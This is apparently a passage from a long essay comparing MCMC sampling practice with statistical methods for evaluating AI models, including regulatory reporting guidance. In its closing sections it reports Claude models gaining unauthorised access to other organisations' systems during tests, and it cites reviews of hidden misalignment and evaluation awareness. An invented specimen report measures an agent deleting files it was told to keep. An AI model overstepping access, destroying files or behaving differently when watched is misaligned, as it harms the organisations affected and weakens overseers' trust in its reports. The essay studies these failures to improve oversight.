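The selection of questions also limits what the scores represent. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The test therefore exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who never sends pictures would probably see far fewer mistakes. These choices are sensible for finding weaknesses, and they don't affect the main result, that a high average can hide inconsistent answers.

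### The narrower claim

An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by claiming less. "This version of the model, with these settings, refused 40% of these requests" describes a distribution that certainly exists, because the evaluator has sampled from it. Geyer's million steps could not support even that kind of claim. More samples do improve the estimate for this narrower claim, though scoring errors still limit its accuracy.

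Narrow claims can be useful. SecureBio could show that an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening without knowing how often users make such requests, and that result was enough for OpenAI to change the model. A developer can also run the same prompts on each new version to see whether a known fault has returned, although the comparison would be unreliable if the model had learned to recognise those prompts.

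Bayesian statisticians accept a similar restriction. An MCMC estimate describes the posterior for one model, one prior and one set of data, and even a perfect sampler can't show that the model fits the world. Statisticians have to check the fit separately, and Gelman complained in 1996 that many users never did. Evaluators can make a similar check by comparing test results with what the AI model does in use.

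## Alternatives to sampling

The objections to sampling matter only if some other method gives better answers. Bayesian statisticians had several methods before MCMC, and each still works well on some problems, but all work poorly on models with many parameters. Evaluators of AI models can also sometimes avoid sampling, by reading a probability directly from the model or calculating it from the model's weights. So far, these methods work for only a few of the rates evaluators want to know.

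### Conjugate priors and the Laplace approximation

With a conjugate prior, the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, and the integral in Bayes' rule has a known solution. One example is the earlier case of an AI model that answered 19 of 20 questions correctly, with a uniform prior on its success rate p. The posterior is proportional to p¹⁹(1 − p), the integral is exactly 1/420, and the posterior mean is 20/22, or 91%.

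A simple regression can have hundreds of coefficients and still have a conjugate prior. The difficulty comes from having several layers, as models with many parameters usually do. In the school example, no standard prior gives a formula for the averages and both variances together, so the Gibbs sampler draws them in turn.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. For d parameters,

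∫ h(θ) dθ ≈ h(θ̂) × (2π)^(d/2) / √(det H)

where h is the numerator in Bayes' rule, θ̂ is the location of its peak, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log h at that point. In the example with 20 questions, this gives 0.00230 for an integral of 0.00238. But it also puts the posterior mean at 95% instead of 91%, and allows success rates above 100%.

The posterior is usually closer to a normal curve when there are more data per parameter. The school model is an extreme case. With a flat prior on the between-school variance, the joint density of all 53 unknowns has no highest point, because it grows without limit as that variance approaches zero and the 50 school averages coincide. This happens even if the narrow spike contains almost no probability. An analyst can avoid the spike by first integrating out the averages by hand, but must do this separately for each kind of model.

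### Quadrature and importance sampling

Quadrature estimates an integral by a weighted sum of the function's values at chosen points. For example, a three-point Gauss–Hermite rule estimates the average of a function under a standard normal distribution from its values at −√3, 0 and √3, with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The rule is exact for every polynomial up to degree five.

With several parameters, the usual approach is to combine the points for each parameter in every possible way. The number of combinations then grows rapidly with the number of parameters, as it does for the grid described earlier. Five points per parameter already make 15,625 combinations for six parameters. *Bayes-Hermite quadrature* (O'Hagan, 1991) put the practical limit at about six or seven parameters.

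Importance sampling, described earlier as a way to estimate rare outputs, avoids the grid and keeps the draws independent. If p is the target density and q is the one the user draws from, then

estimate = (1/N) Σ g(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

In *Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani show that the best importance sampling density q for estimating the integral of g(x)p(x) is proportional to |g(x)|p(x). If g is never negative, a single draw from this density gives the exact integral, but the user must already know the integral to construct the density.

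When there are many parameters, a slightly wrong q gives a few draws nearly all the weight. Suppose the target is a standard normal distribution for each parameter, and q is one and a half times as wide. By the usual measure, each parameter divides the effective sample size by 1.2. A draw from q is then worth 0.83 draws from the target with one parameter, 1/40 of a draw with 20 parameters, and about one hundred-millionth with 100.

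MCMC avoids the need to find a single density that matches the whole target, because its proposals only have to suit the area around the chain's current state.

### O'Hagan's case against Monte Carlo

O'Hagan's 1987 paper, "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound", attacked the logic of the method. As Rasmussen and Ghahramani recount, one complaint was that the estimate depends on the sampling density q, which the user chooses arbitrarily. Suppose g(x)p(x) is 0.2 at one sampled point and 0.6 at another. If q is 0.5 at both points, the estimate is (0.4 + 1.2)/2 = 0.8. If q is 0.4 at the first and 0.8 at the second, the same points and values give (0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625.

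The choice of the sampling density q gives no information about the function, so O'Hagan thought it should not affect the answer. An estimate that depends on q violates the likelihood principle, which holds that conclusions should depend on the data only through the likelihood.

O'Hagan also complained that Monte Carlo does not use the locations of the sampled points. Suppose a function equals 1 at the first sampled point and 5 at the second, and the third draw repeats the second point. The Monte Carlo average is 11/3, or about 3.7, even though the third draw adds no information about the function. Averaging the two distinct values gives 3.

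The Metropolis method is especially open to this complaint because the chain counts its current state again whenever it rejects a proposal. In the two-state example, a program that has visited both states has their weights, 1 and 3, which are enough to calculate the probabilities exactly, but the MCMC estimate still depends on how often the chain visited each state.

### Bayesian quadrature

O'Hagan's alternative treats the integral as an unknown to infer from data. The function may have a known formula, but its value at any point is unknown until someone calculates it.

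The user starts with a prior distribution over functions, usually a Gaussian process. Under this prior, the function's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, and values at nearby points are similar. O'Hagan set the correlation between the values at x and x′ to exp(−b(x − x′)²), where a small b corresponds to a smooth function.

Next, the user calculates the function at n points and conditions on the results. This produces a curve that passes through the calculated values, with uncertainty between them. Integrating the curve gives the estimate, and integrating the uncertainty gives an error bar.

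The estimate is again a weighted sum of the function's values, but the weights now depend on where the points are. Evaluating the function again at the same point adds no information. The user can choose the best points in advance, because their positions determine the posterior variance up to a scale factor.

O'Hagan tested the method on 500 random mixtures of two normal curves, each with a true integral of 1. With five points, the typical error was 0.034 for the Gauss–Hermite rule and 0.009 for the best Bayesian rule. Rasmussen and Ghahramani later found that on a simple one-dimensional problem, Bayesian quadrature was more accurate than importance sampling even with the ideal q. But with very few points, it sometimes fitted a function much smoother than the true one and greatly underestimated its error. On a harder problem, it occasionally gave negative estimates of a quantity that can't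 be negative.

### Owen's reply and the 2026 survey

Owen (2019), in *Comment*, answered the philosophical argument and then defended Monte Carlo on practical grounds. A Bayesian may object to treating the sampled points as random once they are known. But the function is also fixed, so by the same reasoning the user should not treat it as random either. The error would then be a single fixed number, and the user could not build a probability interval for it.

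Owen calls Monte Carlo intervals based on the central limit theorem "unreasonably effective". Under mild conditions, with n draws, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the error in the interval's stated coverage in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 therefore divides the estimate's error by 10 and the coverage error by 100. A Bayesian quadrature interval has the right coverage for functions drawn from the prior, but users choose that prior partly for convenience. Owen writes that the resulting probability statement "is not anybody's belief".

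The other problem with Bayesian quadrature is computing time, which is usually proportional to n³ for n points because the user has to solve a system of n equations. In Owen's illustration, a user could make about 2,000 Monte Carlo draws in the time Bayesian quadrature takes to process 128 points. For Bayesian quadrature to keep up with Monte Carlo as computing time increases, its error has to shrink at least as fast as n^(−3/2).

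Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, prove that for one common family of priors the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−α/d), where d is the number of dimensions and α is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. A function of 20 parameters would therefore need about 30 derivatives for the theorem to guarantee that Bayesian quadrature meets Owen's requirement.

Their survey concludes that, apart from some special cases, the method is "presently not a serious competitor" to Monte Carlo in high dimensions. Besides the computation required, they note that the user must integrate the correlation function over the target distribution. This integral has a simple formula mainly for uniform and normal targets, for which few people need MCMC.

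The method is more useful when calculating the function once takes hours, as in some engineering and climate models. O'Hagan was right that Monte Carlo wastes information, but for most high-dimensional problems, using that information takes more computation than drawing extra samples.

The two approaches can also be combined. Owen suggests integrating an approximation of the function exactly, then using Monte Carlo to estimate the average difference between the approximation and the original. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, similarly corrects an AI judge's average with a sample of human labels.

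### Perfect sampling

Perfect sampling keeps the Markov chain but eliminates burn-in error. James Propp and David Wilson published its best-known form, coupling from the past, in 1996. The method runs one copy of the chain from each possible state and uses the same random numbers for all of them. Copies that meet stay together, so once all of them have met, the starting point no longer matters.

For the two-state chain, the program can draw a number u between 0 and 1 at each step. If u is below 1/6, both copies go to A. If u is above 1/2, both go to B. Otherwise each stays where it is. A copy at A therefore moves to B with probability 1/2, and a copy at B moves to A with probability 1/6, as before. At each step the copies have a 1/6 chance of meeting at A and a 1/2 chance of meeting at B, so they meet at A 25% of the time and at B 75%, exactly matching the target.

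Stopping as soon as the copies meet would give the wrong distribution in most chains. For example, if a chain always moves from A to B, and moves from B to A half the time, copies in different states can meet only at B, although the chain spends a third of its time at A. Propp and Wilson therefore fixed the finishing time and moved the starting time further into the past, reusing the random numbers for the later steps, until all the copies agreed at the finish.

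Following every copy is usually impossible. The Ising grid of 100 by 100 sites has 2^10,000 states, but they have an ordering that allows a shortcut. If one copy starts with every site in the first state and another with every site in the second, all the other copies stay between them, so the program only has to follow these two. A typical Bayesian model has infinitely many possible parameter values and no such ordering, so someone has to devise a shortcut for each model.

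Perfect sampling also has limited benefit. If the chain mixes slowly, the copies may take a very long time to meet. In a long run of a chain that mixes well, the bias from the starting point is already small compared with the standard error, which perfect sampling does not remove.

### Reading a model's token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact chance of that answer without sampling. If the chance is one in 100,000, estimating it by sampling with a relative standard error of 10% would take about ten million answers.

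When a behaviour can take many forms, the evaluator can list some of the texts that show it and add up their probabilities. If ten common refusals have a total probability of 30%, the refusal rate is at least 30%, but the evaluator cannot tell from this sum how much higher it is.

When a model reasons before giving a short answer, the evaluator can sample the reasoning and then read off the probability of the answer. Suppose that half of the reasoning texts lead to the correct answer with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. Scoring each sampled answer as right or wrong gives a variance of 0.25 per sample, while using the probabilities gives 0.16, so the evaluator needs 36% fewer samples for the same precision. Gelfand and Smith used the same idea with the Gibbs sampler in 1990. The method saves few samples if the reasoning almost always determines the answer.

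Exact probabilities remove only the noise from sampling answers. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, using them instead of one sampled answer per prompt would reduce the standard error for the wider population from 3.2 points to 2.5.

### Always taking the most likely token

Always choosing the most likely token is equivalent to setting the temperature to zero, which can greatly change the measured rate of a behaviour. Suppose that a model's first token is "Yes" with probability 60% and "No" with probability 40%, and that it helps after "Yes" and refuses after "No". The model would refuse 40% of the time in normal use, but the measured refusal rate would be 0%.

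This procedure may also miss the most probable complete answer. In the earlier example with the answers ab, ba and bb, the program would never produce ab, the most likely answer, because b is the more likely first token. Like a Laplace approximation, the method relies on one point of the distribution, but it does not use the curvature to estimate the spread.

### Calculating behaviour from the network's weights

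The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants to estimate how often a network behaves in a certain way by analysing its weights rather than running it on a sample of inputs. It calls such estimates mechanistic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states this goal as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every type of network should have an estimation method that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. The explanation may be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand.

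A mechanistic method does not allow the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a simple analysis of its structure had predicted an average output of zero. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ until someone supplied a reason why the other inputs should also give 1.

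Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes a few million samples, and multiplying the results gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

Like O'Hagan, ARC objects that sampling ignores what the user could work out about the function. But O'Hagan assumed in advance that the function was smooth, while ARC wants to derive every such assumption from the network itself. ARC is concerned that a model may behave well on every sampled input and still be dangerous on others.

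### ARC's results on random networks

ARC first used small language models to test mechanistic methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, the team then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution. MLPs are basic networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The researchers' method, cumulant propagation, starts with the known input distribution and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn.

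For example, suppose a unit's input z has a standard normal distribution, and the unit outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and an estimate from 10,000 random draws would have a standard error of 0.006. Later layers are harder to calculate because their inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal. The program therefore tracks the means, the covariances and, in the more accurate versions, further quantities that describe departures from a normal distribution.

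Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof applies to units whose output is a polynomial function of their input. In experiments with more common units and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

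The method was especially good at estimating low probabilities. Wu and colleagues compared it with 5,695 random samples, which took a similar amount of computing. Sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,695. The mechanistic method's typical error was still under 30% at about two in a million, a probability a hundred times lower.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current code often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the team has not optimised it for real hardware.

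The bigger limitation is that the method does not yet account for the structure a network gains from training, which random weights lack. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a member of the group, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate. It also acknowledges that analysing a network cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help, so evaluators would still have to sample users' prompts even if they no longer had to sample the model's answers.

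*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the group's executive director, uses GPT-5.6 as an example. Anyone can run the model to measure how often it solves randomly generated maths problems, but no one can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The director puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and thinks failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months.

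Other ways of looking inside models are not yet an adequate alternative to sampling. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms to nearer-term safety work, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. That work may catch individual failures without showing how often they occur.

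### Where evaluators still need to sample

MCMC prevailed over older methods because they could not handle the models statisticians wanted to fit. Evaluators face a similar problem when they measure how often a large model refuses requests, misreports its work or completes a long task. No one can calculate these rates from the weights, and too many different texts count as the same behaviour for anyone to add up their probabilities. Evaluators have a stronger case for sampling than statisticians did, because they can draw independent samples from the model's exact output distribution.

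Anyone with a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a specific short output exactly, which takes less computation than sampling and is more accurate. Similarly, a conjugate prior makes MCMC unnecessary for a simple model.

The objection to ordinary sampling is correct for very rare behaviour, since measuring a one-in-a-billion failure would take an impractical number of samples. But the mechanistic methods that do better have so far worked only on small or random networks. For a large trained model, an evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific rare text, but cannot reliably measure the total probability of all the texts that count as the failure.

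## What must be reported before a sampled estimate is relied on

No practical check guarantees that a Markov chain has explored its whole target distribution. Regulators still accept MCMC if users explain how they ran the chains and checked for errors. Official guidance for AI evaluators now calls for much the same information, but the most recent international document leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

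### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) covers using Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a drug trial.

The agency already had experience with such methods. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, after a trial whose main analysis used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier trial. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* notes that the FDA has long accepted Bayesian methods for certain products, but that they have had a limited role in pivotal drug trials. The best-known exception is medical devices, for which the FDA issued guidance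 on Bayesian trials in 2010, 16 years before it did so for drugs. The new draft also fulfils a commitment the FDA made in negotiations with the drug industry.

The FDA (2026) asked in its official notice for comments on the guidance by 13 March, before it began work on a final version. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026), a short summary, still labels the guidance a draft. Even a final version would only make recommendations, but companies have good reason to follow them because the FDA approves their drugs.

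The FDA warns that approximate sampling algorithms can fail, for example when a chain doesn't adequately sample part of the posterior. Before the trial, it wants the company to state the length of burn-in, the number of iterations and chains, the convergence diagnostics, any other important settings, and what the company will do if the chains fail to converge. Afterwards, the company should report the settings it used, explain any departures from the plan, and provide the diagnostics, code and random seeds. The FDA's list does not set a minimum number of draws or name a diagnostic that every chain must pass.

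According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), the central message for companies is that they may use Bayesian methods but have to justify their priors, define success in advance and make their computations transparent enough for the FDA to review.

For complex models, the FDA says it may be necessary to test the computation with simulations before choosing the final model. An analyst could draw a drug effect from the prior, generate artificial trial data from it, run the sampler and see whether the posterior interval contains that effect. Over many repetitions, 90% intervals should contain the drawn effect about 90% of the time. If a company has convergence problems, the FDA wants a fuller account of these tests, including the scenarios and the code.

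A trial's result can depend on the random seed. Suppose a trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug works is at least 97.5%, and the exact probability is 97.6%. With an effective sample size of 1,000, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the trial would fail with roughly four seeds in ten. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 94,000 effective draws. Reporting one favourable seed makes the result reproducible but not reliable, though the FDA can use the code to rerun the analysis with other seeds.

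The FDA guidance uses "effective sample size" to mean the amount of information in a prior, which might be equivalent to data from 40 patients, for instance. This figure does not measure the precision of the chain, which needs its own effective sample size or Monte Carlo standard error. The FDA's list of MCMC settings does not include either.

### Counterparts in an AI evaluation

The FDA wrote its list for clinical trials, but most of the items have a counterpart in AI evaluation.

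| What the FDA asks for | Counterpart in an evaluation report |
|---|---|
| Length of burn-in | None for separate answers; for conversations, the opening and the turns that count |
| Number of iterations | Number of prompts and, separately, of answers per prompt |
| Number of chains | None for separate answers; for long-running agents, the number of fresh starts |
| Convergence diagnostics | None for separate answers; the nearest equivalent is a check for caching and shared files |
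| Algorithm settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, instructions and tools |
| Plan for failed convergence | Rule for crashed runs and answers that no one can score |
| Simulations that test the computation | Trial run on a program with a known rate of the behaviour |
| Departures from the plan | The same |
| Software versions and code | Model version, provider and evaluation code |
| Seeds | Seeds for choosing prompts, and full logs of the answers |
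| Justification of the prior, and results with other priors | Source of the prompts, and results with other mixes of prompts |
| Comparison of the statistical model with the data | Comparison of the test rate with the rate in actual use |

Settings deserve more attention in an AI evaluation than in MCMC. In the Metropolis method, the proposal rule affects how quickly a chain mixes but not its stationary distribution, so analysts who use different rules should eventually get the same answer. Changing an AI model's temperature changes the distribution being measured, so results obtained at different temperatures may never agree. A report that omits the temperature therefore doesn't fully define the rate it gives.

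Seeds are less useful in AI evaluation because a hosted model may give a different answer even with the same seed. The evaluator should keep the original answers so that someone else can score them again.

To find mistakes in the evaluation software, the evaluator can run it on a program whose behaviour is known, for example a script that misbehaves in exactly 5% of runs, and check that it reports about 5%. This would test the counting and some of the scoring, but not whether the prompts resemble those of real users. An evaluation report also needs the judge's error rates and any signs of evaluation awareness, neither of which has a close equivalent on the FDA's list.

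### Official guidance for evaluators

In January 2026, the same month as the FDA's draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft guide to testing language models. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary, and writes that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

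In its separate report on statistical models, NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use and what it assumes. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the fixed set of questions but not in the wider population of similar questions. A claim that one AI model is "significantly better" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator says whether it applies to the fixed set or the wider population.

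NIST also shows why an average should be reported with some information about consistency. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two kinds of task, word problems about small tables and logic questions about whether an argument is valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator would learn more by repeating the logic questions and adding new table questions, but could not tell this from the two averages alone.

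NAAIMES, the international network whose members include the UK and the US, published more specific advice in July 2026. It recommends running several trials per item, using power analysis to choose the number of items where possible, and reporting standard errors or intervals. It also recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, sampling settings, prompt templates and exact code version, and keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions. They should also report any statements by the model that suggest it is aware of being evaluated.

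NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice, and describes it as agreeing on the experiments and draft reports before starting to work with the model. It also warns that adjusting prompts or settings on the items that supply the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose 20 wordings of a prompt work equally well, and each measured score has an independent random error of 3 points. The highest-scoring wording will on average seem 5.6 points better than it is. Testing that wording on new questions removes this bias, just as a fresh MCMC run removes the bias from choosing burn-in by looking at the output.

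As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for these adjustments and the rest for the final test. Holding items back protects the result but makes it less precise. Keeping 100 of 400 items for the final test, for example, doubles the standard error. NAAIMES adds that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with a very large set can use a smaller share for adjustments.

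The advice mainly covers tests of what models can do. NAAIMES explicitly leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. An evaluator who wants to estimate how often an agent lies about its work can use most of the advice on sampling and records, but gets little help deciding what the estimate means.

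Some rules are less voluntary, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to NAAIMES, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in the real world, which a confidence interval alone cannot establish.

### A specimen report

In the following invented report, an evaluator estimates how often an agent working on coding tasks deletes a file it was told to keep.

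| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, provider, dates, temperature 1, default instructions and tools |
| Tasks | 400, drawn at random from 9,000 that staff gave the previous model in June |
| Runs | 5 per task, 2,000 in all, each with a fresh copy of the files |
| Result | Deletion in 120 runs, or 6.0% |
| 95% interval for tasks of this kind | 4.4% to 8.1% |
| 95% interval for these 400 tasks | 5.3% to 6.7% |
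| Scoring | Automatic comparison of files before and after each run |
| Human check of scoring | No errors in the 120 flagged runs or in 300 unflagged runs from different tasks |
| Failed runs | 14 crashes, all repeated under a rule set in advance |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | In 52 runs; deletion rate of 5.9% without them |
| Departures from the plan | None |
| Records | Code, tasks and full logs available to reviewers |

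The correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5 in this example, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 667 independent ones, and using 667 as the sample size in the Wilson formula gives the wider interval. An evaluator who treated all the runs as independent would have reported 5.0% to 7.1%.

The human check limits how many deletions the automatic comparison could have missed. By the rule of three, finding none in 300 unflagged runs means up to about 1% of unflagged runs could still contain one, which could raise the deletion rate by 0.9 points. If people had checked only 30 unflagged runs, the limit would be almost 10%, and the true rate could be around 15%. The report should therefore include the number of runs checked, because "a person found no errors" would be true in both cases.

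The entry for tasks records that staff set them in June, so the wider interval applies only to similar tasks. Outside customers may use the agent differently.

For comparisons between models, Chandrahas proposes a one-line format with the difference in scores, its 95% interval, the result of a significance test and the number of questions. This would be much better than two bare percentages, but it omits the settings and the source of the questions, which can matter even for well-known benchmarks. In the MMLU comparison that Chandrahas reanalysed, the published table does not show whether all nine scores came from the same test software or whether some came from the companies' own reports.

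System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, can allow such checks by giving counts. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave a 0.063% rate of serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 replayed coding tasks. One case in about 1,600 tasks would give the same rate but a much wider interval, from 0.01% to 0.36%.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Developers also use test results as part of wider arguments about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that dangerous hidden misalignment in its models is unlikely, drawing on experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones and its assessment of their behaviour. The section on limitations has four main headings: hidden capabilities, sudden changes as models get larger, evaluation awareness, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A larger sample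 from the same tests would do little to address any of these problems.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

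The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. None of these criticisms concerns sampling error, so narrower intervals would not have answered them.

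Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the limits of their review. They described it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication review.

METR had much more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

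Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could check little of its evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from it.

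Drug companies keep secrets too, but in its draft the FDA asks them for their code, and it can refuse approval. METR could examine confidential evidence at Anthropic, but it cannot stop a release if the evidence is poor.

### Arguments for and against reporting rules

The main argument for reporting rules is that they expose weak estimates. A claim that a model never misbehaved is much less impressive when readers know that the evaluator collected 20 answers. In MCMC, reporting the number of chains and their starting points would show a reviewer that a million-step run had only one starting point. Rules also change what researchers calculate. Chandrahas reports that reviewers increasingly ask for error bars, but that most researchers have left them out because they would have had to write the code themselves.

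A fixed pass mark can also lead reviewers to reject good estimates. Gelman used to accept values of R̂, the statistic that compares chains, below 1.1 or 1.2, while Margossian and Gelman cite a newer recommendation of 1.01. In their influenza example, all five runs with only 40 retained draws gave medically useful estimates, but three would have failed the 1.01 standard because the statistic was too noisy with so few draws. Margossian and Gelman warn that diagnostics can justify endless doubt, since a chain might always have missed some region. A reviewer who demanded proof that it had not would never accept an estimate.

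A chain can pass its diagnostic checks and still give a wrong answer. If the posterior doesn't exist, the chain may still run for a million steps and appear to have converged, as Geyer's did. Publishing its seed would only let others reproduce the wrong answer. The FDA's request for a justified prior is more likely to reveal this error than its request for diagnostics, because the error is in the model.

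A large sample can also mislead if it omits relevant cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. An error bar calculated from the 141,000 transcripts would not have accounted for those outside the scan.

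Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence of how well the search works. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The known incidents may also be easier to detect than unknown ones, since all four came from tests built by the same partner.

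The episode is a reason for disclosure as well as caution. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR. Reporting only the first scan's size and result would not have revealed the error.
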